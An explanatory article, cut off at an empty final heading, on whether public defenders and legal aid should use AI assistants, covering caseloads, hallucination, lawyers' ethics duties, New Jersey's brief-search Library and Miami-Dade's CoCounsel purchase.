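# Should public defenders and legal aid use AI assistants, and under what safeguards?

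## The right to a lawyer, the shortage of lawyers, and how AI assistants work

A public defender is a lawyer in a government-funded office who defends people who face criminal charges and cannot afford a lawyer. Legal aid is free or subsidised legal help for people with low incomes; in the United States the term usually means help with civil matters such as housing, benefits and family law. Most public defender and legal aid organisations have more clients than they can serve well, and in the past few years some have begun to use AI assistants. These are programs built on a large language model that search, summarise, draft or answer questions for a lawyer or a member of the public. A client can lose a home or years of liberty because an AI assistant made an error, or because a lawyer had only two hours for the whole case. Much of the argument about AI in these offices is about how those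 two dangers compare.

### A right in criminal cases, and mostly none in civil ones

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution entitles a person accused of a crime to the assistance of counsel. For a long time, it did little for poor defendants in state courts, where most prosecutions take place. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the Supreme Court held that states had no general duty to provide a lawyer to a defendant who could not pay for one. In 1961, a Florida court tried a drifter named Clarence Earl Gideon for breaking into a pool hall. Gideon asked for a lawyer, but the judge refused, so he defended himself and the jury convicted him. He petitioned the Supreme Court from prison. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (18 March 1963), the Court overruled *Betts* and required states to provide counsel at trial to defendants too poor to hire their own. Justice Hugo Black wrote that lawyers in criminal courts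 "are necessities, not luxuries". Florida tried Gideon again that August, and the jury acquitted him after an appointed lawyer showed the weak points in the prosecution's case.

The Court later extended the right to minor charges that end in a jail sentence. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), it held that a client who wants a conviction overturned because of a lawyer's bad work must show both that the work fell below a reasonable standard and that there is a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result. Few clients manage this, so an error that an AI assistant introduces and a lawyer misses is hard to undo after the verdict.

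American law has no comparable general right in civil cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that even parents whose parental rights a state wants to terminate are not always entitled to a lawyer, and left judges to decide case by case. Some states and cities provide lawyers by statute in certain civil cases (New York City, for example, funds lawyers for low-income tenants facing eviction), but a person fighting a debt collector or a benefits agency usually has no right to one.

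The Court provided no funding for the duty it announced in *Gideon*, and the states have met that duty in different ways. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 17 people with experience of public defence, also describes these differences. Some places run offices staffed by full-time, salaried defenders. Others pay private lawyers, called appointed counsel, to take cases through court appointments, government contracts or programmes managed by nonprofits. The money comes from state budgets, county budgets or both, and from Congress for cases in federal court.

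How public defense is funded affects which lawyers can buy software. One defender told Cheong and colleagues that the county had to approve every new expense, and that approval was slow and uncertain. A lawyer in Washington State who takes public cases without the support of a defender office had no subscription to Westlaw, one of the two big commercial legal databases, and relied on the free one included with state bar membership.

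The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which Congress created in 1974, is now the largest single funder of civil legal aid for low-income Americans. It passes more than 90% of its money to 132 independent nonprofits, which have more than 800 offices in total. State grants, donations and interest on lawyers' client accounts supply much of the remaining funding for civil legal aid.

### How short of lawyers these systems are

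The usual standard for criminal defence workloads is the National Public Defense Workload Study, published in 2023 by the RAND Corporation, the National Center for State Courts, a committee of the American Bar Association and the Law Office of Lawyer Hanlon. The researchers asked a panel of 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers how many hours a competent defence takes for each type of case. Dividing a working year of 2,080 hours by that figure gives a lawyer's maximum annual caseload for that type.

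| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per lawyer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
| Less serious misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |

These caseload limits are much stricter than the 1973 guideline they were meant to replace, which allowed 150 felony or 400 misdemeanour cases per lawyer a year. They also leave no time for holidays, illness or training.

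Real caseloads can be several times higher. Cheong and colleagues cite Utah defenders with as many as 525 misdemeanours each. Even if all of these were of the less serious kind, they would take about 7,200 hours, or three and a half working years. Some Louisiana defenders have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves about two hours per client in a working year. Shortly after the study came out, the ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties group that campaigns for more defence funding, calculated that Los Angeles public defenders' caseloads required at least 4,160 hours per lawyer per year, twice the hours available.

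The workload standard is based on what experienced defenders think a case needs, but no one has shown that clients get measurably better results when their lawyers meet it. This weakness matters when a public defender's office goes to court over its workload, as San Francisco's has.

Mano Raju, the city's elected public defender, began turning away some new cases in May 2025. His office declared itself "unavailable" to new clients one day a week, according to the Daily Journal. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) quoted Raju as saying his lawyers averaged 60 felony and 135 misdemeanour cases at a time, above the upper limits of 40 and 80 recommended by a 2025 Southern Methodist University study. He blamed a rise in prosecutions and the growing volume of digital and video evidence. The district attorney filed about 8,000 cases in 2025, up from about 5,600 in 2021.

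Judge Harry Dorfman of the San Francisco Superior Court did not accept this. In January 2026 he ordered Raju to stop declining cases, and in March he held Raju in contempt and fined him $26,000, or $1,000 for each of 26 refusals. Dorfman found that the office had enough staff because supervisors could carry more cases and the office could stop putting two lawyers on some felonies. The workload studies deserved consideration, he wrote, but "they are not California law". The San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026) answered that it was still taking the vast majority of new felony cases and that the judge had disregarded its expertise. Raju appealed. Ruskin (2026), in *SF Public Defender Mano Raju Hits Appeals Court*, reported that a state appeals court heard the case in November 2026 and should decide within 90 days of the hearing, and that the fine is on hold in the meantime.

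In February 2026, a judge in Clackamas County, Oregon, reached the opposite conclusion on a similar question, deciding that lawyers at two nonprofit defender organisations need not take cases beyond their capacity (Bartholomew, 2026, *2 public defense nonprofits allowed to limit caseloads, Oregon judge rules*). The Oregon Supreme Court had just ruled that courts must dismiss the case of a defendant who goes without a lawyer for too long, which the Associated Press expected to end more than 1,400 prosecutions.

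Courts disagree about what counts as too much work, and this matters for the use of AI. Raju told the Associated Press that everyone on his team could halve their workload and still have more than a full-time job. If so, an assistant that doubled every lawyer's speed would still leave the office short of lawyers. But it would be one more reason to refuse the office new lawyers if Dorfman is right. An office that saves hours with software will have to decide, or have a judge or county board decide for it, whether to use those hours for better defences or more cases.

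The shortage is larger in civil matters, and less visible, because most people who lack a lawyer never reach a lawyer's waiting list. The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults by NORC at the University of Chicago, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. The figure was 94% in rural households. Among people who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% cited worries about cost. Of all low-income respondents, 53% doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. Many of the problems counted never became lawsuits. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and some people with such problems now ask a chatbot.

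The people whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed thought AI could help defenders most with evidence, by transcribing, summarising and connecting large volumes of recordings and digital records. They saw a narrower role for it in legal research and in communicating with clients, and hardly any in court or in deciding on a strategy. Most of them (59%) had not used AI for work. They are a small and atypical group. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers directly but few replied, and six of the 17 participants are now law professors. Still, their ranking fits what Raju said about video, and it suggests that AI is less promising for writing briefs, the use that has drawn the most headlines.

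### How a language model writes, and why it can invent a source

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds to questions instead of only continuing text.

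To answer a lawyer's question, the software feeds the question into the function, which returns a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it.

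In legal writing, "Wainwright" follows "Gideon v." so often that the model gives it nearly all the probability and completes the name correctly. A narrower question, such as whether police in one state may search a parked car based on an anonymous tip, may depend on a state appeals court decision that appears twice in the training text, or never. The model still produces the likely next tokens, which at the place for a citation in a brief are a pair of surnames, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page and a year. Nothing in the basic procedure looks the case up. Lawyers and engineers call the result a hallucination, which means invented output that an AI system presents as fact.

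Small uncertainties also add up. Suppose that a citation has six parts and that the model gets each part right nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole citation is right only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power), yet each part looks ordinary. A language model can easily produce a fake citation that looks real, while a human forger would have to work at it.

Most legal products now add a search step. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, and it works roughly like this:

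1. The developer splits a collection of documents, such as a state's court decisions or an office's old briefs, into short passages and builds an index of them. The index usually stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search for "car" can also find "vehicle".
2. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index and picks out the passages that match best.
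3. It places those passages in front of the language model together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer, token by token as before, with links to the passages.

When an assistant retrieves documents to answer a question, those documents exist, and the lawyer can open the link and read the original. The developer can also add new decisions without retraining the model. Cheong and colleagues list retrieval among the main attempts to reduce hallucination, but in tests they cite, two commercial AI legal research products still gave incorrect information in 17 to 34% of cases.

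The errors that remain are harder to spot than an invented case. A search for cases on the right to a lawyer will find *Betts v. Brady*, which is a real decision. A language model given a passage from it could easily write that "states need not appoint counsel in every felony case", which was the law for 21 years until *Gideon* overruled *Betts* in 1963. The search might instead return the passage in *Betts* where Justice Black argues that poor defendants must have lawyers. Black was dissenting in *Betts* and wrote for the Court only in *Gideon*. An answer that attributes the passage to the Court would use a genuine quotation but reverse the holding of *Betts*. A program that checks only whether a cited case exists would pass both answers.

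The search may also miss the decision that controls the question, and the user may not notice because an answer built from less relevant passages reads just as fluently. Omissions are worse in evidence work. If an assistant summarises forty hours of body-camera video and leaves out the moment when an officer contradicts the written report, the summary contains no false sentence for anyone to catch. Cheong and colleagues warn that bias could also distort transcripts of calls from jail, citing research in which language models treated speakers of African American English more harshly than others.

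### What a lawyer owes the client and the court

American states license lawyers and set rules for their conduct, and most of these rules closely follow a model that the American Bar Association drafts. The association cannot discipline lawyers, but state bars and courts take its ethics opinions seriously. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the usual starting point on generative AI. Besides communication with clients and fees, the opinion covers four duties that matter most to an office considering an AI assistant.

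Competence means the knowledge, skill and preparation that a case requires. Under the opinion, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can do and where it fails, but need not become an expert in AI. The lawyer must also check the tool's output to a degree that fits the tool and the task. This checking is called verification, and in its strict form it means comparing each factual and legal statement with its original source before relying on it.

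How strictly lawyers must check an assistant's output is disputed, because an assistant whose every sentence needs checking may save no time. The association's committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by hand on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer need not reread every contract. Cheong and colleagues also call it simplistic to claim that a human must check every output by hand, although the defenders they interviewed wanted human verification to be mandatory. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025), an article in a law journal of the University of North Carolina, argues that looking for fake cases is not enough, because verification requires legal reasoning and judgement about the output. The contract example also applies poorly to criminal defence, because testing a sample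 shows how often a tool goes wrong on average, not whether it went wrong on the one recording that would have cleared the client.

Confidentiality covers nearly everything that a lawyer learns while representing someone. If a tool may learn from what users type into it, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering such information, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. This is why offices look for a closed system, a tool whose data stay under the office's control and do not train outside models. The defenders in the Princeton interviews put confidentiality ahead of every other concern. One of them wanted a "closed universe" in which to give the tool as much information as possible. That lawyer had noticed an awkward fact about these assistants, which is that they are most useful with exactly the material that is most dangerous to share. (Whether prosecutors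 can demand to see a client's own conversations with a chatbot is a matter of attorney-client privilege, and the subject of *United States v. Heppner*.)

The duty of supervision makes the lawyers who run an office responsible for its policies and training, and for the work of its paralegals and outside suppliers. A chief defender who gives staff an AI assistant without policies or training has not met this duty. The duty of candour forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of law or fact to a judge and requires the lawyer to correct one already made. In federal court, anyone who signs a filing also certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry into it, and a judge can punish a breach with a sanction such as a fine. A mistake made by software does not excuse a lawyer from any of these duties.

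Formal Opinion 512 was written when most lawyers knew AI as a tool that answered questions. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026, cover the same four duties. The association also wrote separate guidelines for recording and summarising conversations, public-facing AI systems, free legal work and "agentic AI". Agentic AI means systems authorised to act without a person approving each step, for instance by sending a message or submitting a form. According to Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, the association wants to keep legal decisions in human hands, reduce bias and prevent the unauthorised practice of law, which means giving legal services without a licence. The guidelines are advice and, as the compliance firm Captain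 Compliance points out in *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), do not amend the state's binding rules of conduct.

Florida may adopt a stricter rule. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported in December on a proposed advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgement.

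### A lawyer, a caseworker and a person alone

These duties all fall on lawyers, but people who aren't lawyers also use AI assistants for legal problems. The harm a wrong answer causes depends on who reads it.

A lawyer can open the cited case, recognise a dissent and notice that a precedent from 1942 seems wrong. A lawyer also risks their licence by not checking. The danger is haste, because the defender with 525 misdemeanours has the most to gain from an assistant and the least time to check its work. If the defender misses an error, the client can go to jail.

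A legal aid caseworker, such as a paralegal or a benefits adviser, often knows one field very well, sometimes better than the supervising lawyer. But caseworkers might lack the training to tell whether a court decision supports the statement it is cited for, and in the United States they generally may not give legal advice on their own authority. They also handle many cases, so if an AI assistant puts the wrong appeal deadline into a standard letter, the mistake can reach many tenants before anyone complains to the supervising lawyer.

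A self-represented litigant, a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer, has nobody to catch a fabricated citation and often no legal database to check it against. Judges can still impose sanctions, since Rule 11 applies to people who sign their own filings. By April 2026, one tracker that Cheong and colleagues cite had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations, involving 803 self-represented litigants and 509 lawyers. Those figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings in either group used AI and contained no fabricated citations. Whether self-represented litigants should avoid AI also remains an open question, because a tenant facing eviction within days may have no other help, while a defender can read the file without the assistant. An answer that is usually right could help the tenant keep their home or cause them to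 miss a deadline.

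## New Jersey: a search tool built inside the public defender's office

In July, the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) launched the OPD Resource Library, a search engine for briefs that its lawyers have written over the past 25 years. The office is a state agency with 66 locations. It handles criminal cases in New Jersey's Superior Court and represents parents and children in child welfare cases. Princeton University researchers Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson built the Library with the office's lawyers, and two state technology agencies helped deploy it.

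The Library imitates something the lawyers already did. A defender who got a case outside their usual field often asked a colleague for a brief from a similar case. If an experienced appeals lawyer wrote it, the brief set out the governing rule, the main precedents and the arguments that follow from them, which is most of what a newcomer to the subject needs. But the defender had to know whom to ask, and the files sat on different servers in different offices. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *FY 2026 Year in Review* (2026) calls the old practice "Frankenbriefing", meaning that lawyers stitched arguments together from outdated or scattered files.

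### The chatbot the office tried first

Before settling on a search engine, the office tried NotebookLM, a Google product that uses retrieval-augmented generation to write answers from documents the user uploads. The State Bar of Wisconsin explains that it works only with those documents, so it will not find the controlling case in a lawyer's state or warn of a recent change to a statute. In the New Jersey trial, NotebookLM had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on, and experienced defenders asked it 100 questions. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* that 66% of the answers had problems.

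They describe three main types of failure:

- hallucinations, such as invented citations, and incorrect references to the source documents;
- answers that did not deal with the finer points of the legal context;
- answers that were incomplete, too long or full of unrelated information.

The paper does not report how many answers fell into each group, so the 66% is not a hallucination rate. The trial counted an answer as a problem whether it was long-winded, which wastes a minute of the lawyer's time, or cited an invented precedent, which could end up in front of a judge.

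The researchers give no date for the trial, but it probably took place in 2024 or 2025. Stammbach and Henderson's launch post traces the project to 11 April 2024, when then-Governor Phil Murphy announced the partnership with Princeton. In 2025 Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the office, told an OECD meeting that defenders could already type a legal question into the search tool. By then the office had evidently chosen search over generated answers.

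Google has kept improving NotebookLM since its release in 2023, and language models have become much better since the trial, so the 66% figure describes an older version of the product. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 100 questions with a newer model, so how often a current assistant would fail is unknown. Stammbach and colleagues note that the difficulties defenders have with AI in legal research could change rapidly as the technology advances.

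The trial also gives little support to a broader claim in the launch statement from the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, that tests had shown commercial AI systems to be unsuited to the language, legal reasoning and security needs of public defence. NotebookLM is the only commercial system for which the researchers give an error rate, and Google made it for general use, not legal research. In the trial it had only a few briefs to draw on, while the finished Library has thousands, and no one tested both on the same 100 questions.

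The office also uses AI that generates text. According to its annual review, its lawyers use AI research tools inside commercial legal databases to summarise court opinions, compare legal standards and verify citations. It is also testing AI tools that help investigators and other staff organise evidence and build timelines. The review gives no error rates for any of these tools.

Stammbach and colleagues also considered searching all New Jersey and federal court decisions, but decided against it because the search could return decisions that are no longer good law. They cite an estimate that appeals courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Commercial databases flag overruled cases, but the researchers had no reliable way to detect them automatically, so they limited the search to material that defenders already used and trusted.

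### From 2,896 briefs to five passages

The Library works in the following steps:

1. The collection holds 2,896 appellate briefs, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives, which include instructions from the state's attorney general.
2. A language model splits these documents into about 140,000 passages, cutting where the subject changes. The passages average about 134 words.
3. An embedding model, a language model trained for search, computes the list of numbers that stands for each passage's meaning (its embedding).
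4. When a defender types a query, the embedding model turns the query into a list of numbers too, and the software finds the passages whose lists are closest to it.
5. A reranker, which is a slower and more careful model, can then read the query together with each of the best candidates and score them again.
6. The defender sees five passages, with the newest first, and the title and filing date of the brief that each comes from. The original PDF opens with the passage highlighted.
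7. A language model also writes a short summary of the legal issue and the facts of each case, to help the defender decide which briefs to open.

A common way to measure closeness in step 4 is to multiply the two lists number by number, add the results, and divide by both lists' geometric lengths. The answer is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists that have nothing in common. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a query about consent to a car search had the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) would score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model learns them from examples of text, and no one chooses what each number stands for.

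Lawyers' own judgements can make a reranker more accurate. Stammbach and colleagues trained one on passages that the office's defenders had marked as relevant or irrelevant, and tested it on queries they had held back. It classified 85.1% of the passages correctly, compared with 74.5% for the best rerankers without this training and 67.1% for calling every passage relevant.

The summaries in step 7 are the only new text the defender reads, and the designers have tried to make them hard to misuse. Users must click to see a summary, which appears with a warning in large bold type that it is AI-generated and may be incomplete or wrong. The page also blocks copying and pasting. The instructions tell defenders to use the summary only to judge whether a document is worth reading. A lawyer could still retype the summary into a brief, but it is easier to copy the original passage, which a colleague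 wrote.

### What the test searches measured

During development, experienced defenders ran 194 searches over three rounds. Each search returned up to five passages, which they could mark as relevant or irrelevant and comment on. They judged 85.6% of the passages returned, and marked 66% of the passages they judged as relevant.

An irrelevant passage also does much less damage than a wrong answer. If two of the five passages are about something else, the defender can see this by reading them and move on. But wrong sentences in a generated answer look just like the correct ones, so the defender has to check every sentence. A search tool can therefore be useful even with an error rate that would be dangerous in a tool that generates answers.

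But the 66% leaves out everything the system failed to return. A defender who marks five passages has no way of knowing that a better one was sixth, or six-hundredth. To measure this, researchers use a score called Recall@5, which for a single query is

Recall@5 = relevant passages among the first five results ÷ all relevant passages in the collection.

Suppose a collection holds three passages on whether police may order a passenger out of a car. If only one of them appears among the first five results, Recall@5 for that query is 1/3, or 33%. If a second query has two relevant passages and the search finds both (100%), and a third has four and the search finds none (0%), the average over the three queries is 44%.

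The office's internal documents are confidential, so Stammbach and colleagues built a public dataset for this test from 170 of the defenders' real queries and about 96,000 passages from public briefs and directives. The researchers, half of whom were in law school or had finished it, marked 543 passages as relevant. They tested eight ready-made embedding models on a version with names and other identifying details removed. The best model's first five results included, on average, 37.08% of the passages marked relevant to a query.

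The score probably makes the search look worse than it is. Many briefs make the same argument, so a defender who finds one good version may not need the other two. The score also depends on how the researchers found the relevant passages. For each query, they gathered 110 to 160 candidates, filtered them with AI models, and read at most seven. A search gets no credit for returning a useful passage that was not among those seven.

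The internal figures, by contrast, inflate the score of one model, NV-Embed-v2, the researchers warn. It scored 51.85% on the office's own documents and 31.27% on the public ones. The first version of the Library showed defenders the five passages that NV-Embed-v2 ranked highest, so any passage they marked as relevant in those searches was one the model had already found. Neither dataset can show how often the Library misses the best brief in the collection, because nobody has read all 2,896 briefs for each query.

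### Why legal benchmarks were a poor guide

The office tried a chatbot partly because language models had done well on legal tests. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, and an experiment had found that law students wrote documents faster with a language model's help. The search experiments are a reason to distrust this kind of evidence.

Researchers usually compare legal search models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Stammbach and colleagues used two. BarExam QA takes its queries from bar exam questions, such as a long story about a passenger who calls a witness to testify that a driver ran a red light, then calls another when the first denies it. LePaRD takes its queries from court opinions. Each query is the text leading up to a quotation, and the model has to find the earlier decision that the judge quoted.

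The defenders' queries average about nine words. One was just "803(c)(27)", the number of a rule on hearsay. In others, defenders asked whether tinted windows are legal in New Jersey or looked for briefs about "community caretaking", the idea that police sometimes act to help people rather than investigate crime. None of the eight earlier American legal search datasets that the researchers reviewed used real queries.

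They trained four smaller embedding models on each benchmark and then tested them on the public defender dataset. They also trained the models on artificial queries they had designed to resemble the defenders' own. The table gives the Recall@5 scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After BarExam QA | After LePaRD | After defender-style queries, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 17.35 | 26.48 |
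| E5-base-v2 | 25.23 | 25.46 | 7.46 | 27.82 |
| E5-large-v2 | 27.40 | 28.11 | 19.41 | 36.26 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 29.35 | 25.37 | 21.04 | 35.32 |

Training on LePaRD made all four models worse at finding what defenders wanted. E5-base-v2's score on that task fell by more than two thirds, while its LePaRD score rose from about 16% to 29%. Anyone choosing a search tool by its LePaRD score would have thought the training improved the model.

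The BarExam QA results are weaker evidence. The researchers conclude that training on existing legal benchmarks lowers performance, and on average it did. But with BarExam QA, three of the four models improved slightly, and the average fell only because Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B lost four points. All four are small models that only search. The experiment shows that a bar exam score is no substitute for testing an assistant on the office's own questions, but it does not show that a large assistant with a high score would do badly in a defender's office.

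For the last column of the table, the researchers first asked a language model to invent a query for each passage in the collection. Training on those queries made three of the four models worse, even though the queries were based on the right documents. The researchers then trained the query-writing model on defenders' real searches paired with the passages they had received. They also discarded the weaker results and passages that held only facts or tables of contents. These changes improved three of the four models on the public dataset.

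The largest gains came when they also expanded each query. Before the search, a language model names the legal issue, states the general rule, applies it and draws a conclusion, which is a method that American law schools teach under the name IRAC. It then writes a longer query, and the search uses the original query, the analysis and the longer query together. With this help E5-large-v2 came within a point of the 37.08% that a model many times its size had scored. (On the office's internal documents the gains were smaller, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B got worse.)

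Other defender offices can now use the public dataset to compare search models. The eight ready-made models rank in much the same order on it as on the internal documents, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. But every query comes from one office in one state, and the researchers advise others to check whether the results hold for them.

### "Reverse 404(b)" and the trouble with rule numbers

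One of the defenders searched for "reverse 404b". Rule 404(b) of New Jersey's rules of evidence limits what a jury may hear about a person's other crimes and bad acts. Usually, a prosecutor may try to tell the jury about a similar crime the client once committed, and the defender will try to keep it out. In a reverse 404(b) case, the defender wants the jury to hear about someone else's similar crimes because they suggest that person committed this one too. For example, if a client is accused of a robbery in which the robber posed as a gas inspector, the defender may have evidence that another man robbed several homes the same way.

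For this query, embedding models always returned passages about the ordinary rule. This is probably because passages on both subjects use nearly the same words (prior acts, similarity, relevance, prejudice), so their embeddings are close together and the word "reverse" barely changes the query's embedding. The difference matters greatly to a defender, because a brief on the ordinary rule argues that the jury should not hear the evidence. It will probably also describe the strict test that prosecutors must meet. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in *State v. Garfole* (1978) that a defendant may use such evidence with less similarity between the crimes, so a hurried lawyer who borrowed from the wrong brief could argue for a harder test than the law requires.

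In this failure, every passage is genuine and links to a real brief. The reranker may not help much, because it can only reorder what the first search found. Expanding the query might help, because the added analysis could include the fact that the defence is offering the evidence against someone else.

The Library also does badly when defenders search by keyword, as many learned to do in older legal databases. Keyword-style queries had the highest rate of unhelpful results, at 38%. For example, the query "803(c)(27)" refers to New Jersey's hearsay exception for a child's statement about a sexual offence. An embedding model searches by meaning, but a rule number has no ordinary meaning, and this one looks almost identical to 803(c)(25), which covers statements against the speaker's interest.

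Older search methods handle exact rule numbers easily. They count how often a search term appears in a passage and give more weight to rare terms. In one common version, the weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the term. If "803(c)(27)" appeared in 14 of 140,000 passages, its weight would be ln(10,000), or about 9.2. If "defendant" appeared in half of them, its weight would be ln(2), or about 0.7. A passage with the exact rule number would therefore rank at the top. Stammbach and colleagues used a keyword search alongside embeddings to collect candidate passages for the public dataset, and running both kinds of search for every query is an obvious fix.

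A search that returns five passages cannot answer some questions. One defender asked whether any published New Jersey opinion had addressed *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision on threats. To answer, a system would need access to every published opinion in the state, and would have to find those that mention *Counterman* and read them to see which discuss it properly. The researchers suggest later adding AI agents that search in several steps. Such an agent would also have to report its conclusions, which means generating the kind of answers the office had wanted to avoid.

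### What the design prevents and what it misses

Stammbach and Henderson (2026) argue in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* that the dangers defenders fear most, such as invented citations and breaches of confidentiality, come mainly from chatbots and other generative AI. They think offices are wrong to reject all AI for those reasons, because search tools can meet a real need at much lower risk.

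They are largely right about invention. The Library cannot make up a precedent in a passage it copies from a brief, and a defender can check the passage against the highlighted original in seconds. A false summary could still lead a defender to skip a good brief, but it is unlikely to end up in a court filing. The highlighted page, however, shows only that a colleague once made the argument, so the defender still has to read the cited decisions to find out whether they support it today.

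Old law is the more serious danger. Of the passages with a known date that defenders marked as relevant, 72% came from documents written in 2019 or earlier. Many of those passages will still be correct, since legal rules can last for decades. But one of the test queries was whether *State v. Pena-Flores* is still good law, and it is not. That 2009 decision generally required New Jersey police to have urgent circumstances before searching a car without a warrant, and the state's supreme court abandoned the requirement in *State v. Witt* in 2015. A defence brief from 2012 would have had good reason to rely on *Pena-Flores*, and its argument could still seem sound to someone reading it today.

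To address this, the designers show newer documents first and include internal documents and directives with alerts about overturned cases. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that the results reflect current law. The newest of the five passages may still be ten years old, and an alert is useful only if it ranks among the five. The office calls the collection expert-vetted, but even a careful supervisor who approved a brief in 2012 did so under the law at that time. Defenders who use the Library therefore still need a commercial database that flags overruled decisions.

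The ranking also doesn't account for whether an argument worked, so a losing argument that matches the query closely can come before a winning one that matches it less well. The researchers say that future versions might include whether a brief contributed to a good result for the client. Sharing briefs across the state also makes the office's arguments more uniform, which Stammbach and colleagues count as a benefit. Uniformity helps when a lawyer in a small office gets the best argument in the state, but a popular brief with a mistake in it could now spread to all 66 offices.

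The strongest argument for the design is confidentiality. The Library uses publicly released models hosted on the state technology office's internal infrastructure, and only the defender's office has access, so no outside AI company receives the queries. This matters even for a search tool because lawyers enter facts about their clients, and the researchers had to leave queries with personal information out of the public dataset. Other offices copying this arrangement should still ask who in the state's technology office can read the search records, since the state also employs prosecutors.

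The launch came more than two years after the governor's announcement, and the office had help from a university research team and two state agencies. A county office that has to ask permission for every new expense could not easily do the same. Stammbach and Henderson suggest that such offices start by putting one person in charge of AI, to work out what the office needs and deal with vendors.

### Hours saved, according to the office

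At the OECD meeting in 2025, Sellitti said, "What once took hours – gathering the core legal arguments – now takes seconds." After the launch, ABA Journal's *New Jersey introduces 'first-of-its-kind' AI tool for public defenders* quoted Sellitti's hope that automating "the mundane" would give lawyers more time with their clients. The office's annual review also says the Library saves valuable time, but gives no figure.

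The claim is plausible, at least for the step it describes. A search across 140,000 passages does take seconds, and asking around for a brief can take a day. But the defender must still read the briefs, check that the cases are good law and fit the argument to the client's facts, and Sellitti said in the same speech that lawyers verify all results. Nobody has published how long the whole task takes with and without the Library. The tool's builders ran the three rounds of testing themselves, and they recorded whether passages were relevant, not how much time the tool saved. The office has since opened the Library to all its lawyers and staff, which leaves no group without it for comparison.

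Neither the researchers nor the office has reported whether defenders who use the Library win more motions to exclude evidence, more reversals on appeal or shorter sentences for their clients. Five months after the launch, many of the appeals in which lawyers have used it will still be pending.

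## Miami-Dade: buying a commercial assistant, and the case for keeping pace with prosecutors

The public defender's office in Miami-Dade County, Florida, bought its AI assistant, CoCounsel, instead of building one. The legal software company Casetext developed CoCounsel on top of OpenAI's GPT-4. It can research a legal question, draft a memo or answer questions about a large set of documents. Because CoCounsel writes new text, Miami's lawyers have more to check than New Jersey's, whose search tool mainly returns passages that a colleague wrote.

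The office is large and has struggled to keep its lawyers. University of Miami's *Carlos J. Martinez* (2025), a profile of the county's elected public defender, lists 75,000 cases a year, nearly 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. About 230 of the employees are lawyers, according to Jacksonville Business Journal's *AI in Law*, so the average is about 326 cases per lawyer. Scheckner reported for Florida Politics that the office lost 61 lawyers in one year and 40 the next, after the state had raised salaries by up to $10,000.

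Martinez says he turned to AI because of those shortages. The office began with clerical work, using software to file tens of thousands of emailed documents in the right clients' folders, a job staff had done by hand.

### What the office bought, and when

Accounts of the CoCounsel purchase disagree. *Miami-Dade Public Defender’s Office Pioneers AI Integration*, an AI company's promotional article reposted on the Mammoth Times newspaper's website, says the office began testing CoCounsel in 2022 and was using it regularly by June 2023, with about 100 licences for lawyers in the felony division. *Public Defenders Showcase Legal Innovation With AI*, published by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates, says the office negotiated licences at a steep discount in 2023 and handed out 100 of them in early 2024. Another AI CERTs article, *Miami Public Defender’s Legal Tech Triumph*,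 says ten lawyers started a pilot in January 2024 and all 200 got access that August. Two of the three accounts date the deal to 2023 or earlier and put the number of licences at about 100, so that version is more likely, but none cites a contract.

Martinez told the business journal that the assistant works like a paralegal who can summarise long documents and suggest questions for witnesses and potential jurors. The reposted article also lists legal research, briefs, memos and preparation for depositions among its uses. For video, the office uses a separate product from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and police body cameras. The product plays recordings from several cameras in sync and produces a single transcript.

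### Price and checking rules

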